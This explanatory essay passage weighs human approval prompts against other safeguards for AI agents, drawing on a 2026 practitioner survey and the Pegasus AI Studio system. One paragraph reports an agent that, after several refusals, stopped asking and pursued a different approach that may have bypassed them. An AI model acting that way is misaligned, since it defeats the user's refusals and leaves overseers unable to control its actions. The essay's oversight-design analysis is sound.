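Passing the test doesn't make an action safe. With a possible loss of $10,000, the expected loss is $10 without an approval prompt, and a reviewer who performs like the testers would reduce it by only $1.36. A spending cap, a backup or a ban might reduce it far more. If an action could do serious harm and people rarely recognise the dangerous cases, human approval shouldn't be the main safeguard.

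The calculation also has to count losses to everyone, including people who have no say in the decision. Skipping a prompt saves the user time, but the email may embarrass someone else. Similarly, faster work at a press benefits the employer, but an accident injures the operator, which is a good reason not to leave the safeguards to the employer's own calculation. Some harms, such as a false statement to the police, are so hard to price that a firm rule is more sensible than an invented dollar figure.

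### How practitioners weigh reversibility

Software practitioners already make a rough version of this judgement. *Let the Agent Do It?*, published in October 2026, draws on interviews with 18 of them as well as its survey. They considered what could go wrong and whether they could undo it, so they worried much less about deleting a file that is easy to restore than about making an irreversible change to the system. In the formula, a good backup reduces L. If someone can restore a deleted folder with 20 minutes of work, the loss is $20 at the wage used above, however valuable the folder is.

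One interviewee relied on backups and on Git, which keeps earlier versions of code, to recover from mistakes. When an agent proposed deleting something, this person asked why and, if there was a good reason, preferred to delete it by hand. Deleting by hand takes more effort than answering a prompt, but it makes the person think about what they are deleting.

The survey shows a similar pattern. Almost all respondents (98.1%) were more willing to grant read-only access than other kinds, and 69.2% were less willing to allow file deletion. Yet 61.7% said they would never give an agent access to sensitive data, the disclosure of which is effectively permanent. And 56.1% would never grant administrator access, which allows almost any change to the machine.

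Someone who would always refuse a request doesn't need a prompt, because a deny rule blocks it without requiring their attention. Prompts are more useful when the answer depends on the circumstances. For example, 67.3% of respondents became more reluctant when a request didn't match the task.

The study recommends that prompts state whether an action can be reversed and how, with stronger warnings or a second confirmation where it can't. That would help users estimate L, though the researchers didn't test whether such prompts improve decisions. The participants were volunteers describing their own habits, so the percentages are a more reliable measure of what people think they would allow than of what they actually allow.

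Refusing one action may not be enough, either. One interviewee turned down several of an agent's requests, after which it stopped asking and continued with a different approach. The interviewee couldn't tell whether the new approach respected the refusals. The researchers suggest letting users choose between rejecting a single action and ruling out every action that serves the same purpose. In the formula, d is worth little if the agent can achieve the rejected result by other means.

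### A scientific system that always asks once

*Pegasus AI Studio* (Thareja, Rynge and colleagues, 2026) describes a system whose agents edit a scientist's project files freely but must ask before submitting a workflow, even if the user has turned off confirmation for routine commands.

A single submission can start a lot of work. One workflow that reanalysed gravitational-wave data ran 350 jobs in 54 minutes. Asking the scientist to approve each job would have meant more than six questions a minute, nearly all about steps the scientist had no reason to refuse. Asking about each edit would also have been tedious, and a bad edit does little harm until someone runs it. Once the workflow is submitted, a mistake starts to use computing time that other researchers may be waiting for.

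Other protections cover the jobs that nobody approves one by one. The agent works under the user's identity and has no access that the user lacks. Before a run starts, the software checks for a common mismatch between the workflow and the computers it will run on, and blocks the run if it finds one. During the run, it flags any step that has lasted at least ten minutes and five times as long as usual. The developers added this check after a step that normally takes seconds occupied a machine for 40 minutes without any visible error.

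Thareja and colleagues have not yet removed the approval requirement for any kind of action, because they first want evidence that agents can do it reliably without correction. After a failed run, the system records whether the user consulted the agent, whether they tried again and how that attempt ended. It then asks the user whether the agent's suggestion fixed the problem.

Records like these could eventually replace the assumed value of p with a measured one, but this takes a lot of data. If an agent resubmitted repaired workflows 3,000 times without a mistake, and the cases were independent, the developers could be about 95% confident that its error rate was below one in a thousand. They had collected no feedback when they published, and most of the system's users so far have been its developers and collaborators who already knew the underlying software.
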